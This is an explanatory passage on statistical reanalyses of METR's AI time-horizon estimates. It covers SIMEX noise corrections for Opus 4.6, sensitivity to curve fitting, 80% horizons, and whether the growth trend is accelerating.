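METR can't remove the noise from its task lengths, but it can add more and see how the time horizons change, a method statisticians call SIMEX (simulation-extrapolation).

Barry multiplied each task length by a random factor centred on 1. For estimated lengths, the logarithm of the factor had a variance of λ × 1.05², and for lengths based on n successful baselines it had a variance of λ × 0.78²/n. The tasks of a few seconds kept their lengths. With λ = 1, the simulation adds as much noise as the lengths supposedly contain already. For each value of λ, Barry generated 200 datasets, calculated the horizons and then fitted the curve

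horizon with added noise / published horizon = e^(cλ)

to find c. The published data correspond to λ = 0. Noise-free data would correspond to λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is the published one multiplied by e^(−c).

The correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, or by 36%. Adding as much noise as the estimated durations already contain raises the fitted horizon by 57%, so the correction divides the horizon by 1.57 to remove the effect of the existing noise.

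Nobody can check this last step directly, because the simulations only add noise. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, 95% of the results for Opus 4.6 ranged from no change to a 150% increase in the time horizon. Dividing the model's 12-hour horizon by 1 and by 2.5 gives a corrected horizon between 4.8 and 12 hours. METR therefore says it can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

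The size of the correction also depends on the curve that METR fits. In this table, the horizons before correction are calculated from the corrected ones and the percentage changes, except for the main model:

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6's results | Before correction | After correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, with a separate slope for each AI | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | −36% |
| Same, but with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | −37% |
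| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | −39% |
| Logistic curve with one slope for all AIs | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | −6% |

The separate slopes are a likely reason for the large corrections. When some tasks are assigned the wrong lengths, a model's successes and failures overlap more along the length scale, which makes its fitted curve flatter. If the model passes most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A slope shared by all models limits how much the errors can flatten any one model's curve.

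Nguyen and Fithian found that the shared slope predicted held-out results better than METR's main model on 11 of 12 measures. This is a reason to prefer a time horizon of about eight hours to one of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, even before correcting for noise. After that correction, the four curves agree much better, at 6.8 to 7.9 hours, but they all use the same noise figures and extrapolation, so they could share the same error.

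The correction makes recent progress look slower because it lowers the horizons of recent models, while METR found that noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If horizons grew from one hour to 12 according to the main model, the correction reduces the growth from 3.6 doublings to 2.9 and makes the doubling time 22% longer. The doubling time would be 58% longer if the correction reduced the 12-hour horizon by 60%, and only about 3% longer with the shared slope.

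SIMEX corrects for noise but not bias, because its simulated errors are centred on the listed lengths. If the typical estimate for a long task is double the true length, Opus 4.6's horizon could still be too long after the correction. If METR's figure of 1.05 includes some of that bias, the simulation adds too much noise and the correction for noise is too large.

### 80% horizons

Noise in the estimated durations tends to make 80% horizons too short. If METR lists a ten-hour task at one hour, a model that reliably completes tasks that really take an hour may fail it every time, and these failures lower the part of the curve where success should be high. According to METR, 80% horizons are more sensitive to such underestimates than to overestimates of shorter tasks. The simulation raised Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by 9% in the main model. Barry suggests a correction of perhaps 20% for 80% horizons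 in general, but can't rule out anything from 0 to 50%.

How an analysis treats estimated tasks may account for much larger disagreements. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) reanalysed METR's results with a statistical model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It defined the 80% horizon as the length at which an AI would pass a randomly chosen task 80% of the time. This horizon was about 5 minutes for an AI model that Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

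Barry had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. After a quick look at the reanalysis's code, Barry guessed that the difference came from the estimated durations. The reanalysis used all the tasks to work out how much difficulty varies at a given length. If METR lists a six-hour task at two hours, it looks like an unusually hard two-hour task, so errors in the estimates make difficulty seem to vary more than it does. This flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. Barry's model handled baselined and estimated tasks separately and calculated horizons from only the baselined ones. It often gave somewhat longer 50% horizons too, although Barry thought this might be due to how the model selected its data.

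### Treating the lengths as uncertain

METR's confidence intervals don't account for errors in the task lengths. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, treating both measured and estimated lengths as uncertain and carrying this uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time.

Allowing for errors in the task lengths made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. If those errors are independent of which tasks happen to be in the suite, they add about 30% to the variance, since 1.14² is 1.30. This fits METR's view that the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty. However, the wider intervals account only for errors that differ from task to task, and an error shared by all the estimates would shift the whole interval.

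Counting failed attempts, which matters most for tasks that no human completed, raised ErnestScribbler's horizons by 28 to 47%. Even if the smallest rise applied to the weakest model and the largest to the strongest, this would add only a fifth of a doubling to the growth between them. That is negligible in a trend of 13 doublings. If horizons grew only sixfold, it would shorten the doubling time by about 7%, which is consistent with the changes of less than 10% that ErnestScribbler found.

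ErnestScribbler could not test whether harder tasks had stronger baseliners, and has asked METR for the data needed to do so. If they did, real progress is faster than it looks. Overestimating the durations of long tasks has the opposite effect, so the two errors could partly cancel.

### Has the recent trend really become faster?

METR's estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when it changed its task suite in January 2026. According to METR, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

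Biased estimates are another possible cause, because the share of task lengths that were estimated more than doubled in the same update. But the changes in individual models' horizons don't fit this explanation well. Overestimated long tasks should raise the horizon of Opus 4.5 the most, because it was the strongest of these models, but GPT-5's rose five times as much. Overestimates also can't explain why GPT-4's horizons fell.

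The time-horizon trend is steeper on METR's new task suite than on the old one, and estimated durations may be the main reason. METR could test this by refitting both suites with only the tasks that people were timed on, for models up to GPT-5. Those tasks are long enough for this range of models, since METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If the trend were still steeper on the new suite, the estimates would not be the main reason.

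Even if every task length were exact, it would be hard to tell whether growth is accelerating. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* treated the human times as known and fitted four growth curves, which described the existing data about equally well. The average forecast date for a one-month horizon was September 2028 with steady exponential growth and November 2027 with a quadratic curve, in which growth speeds up. To tell such curves apart, researchers need accurate horizons for the newest models, and those horizons depend most on the lengths of the longest tasks.

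These tests on the 228-task suite don't carry over to the harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026. For example, capping task lengths at eight hours would give many of the new tasks the same length. Kinniment and colleagues published separate robustness checks for the new tasks.
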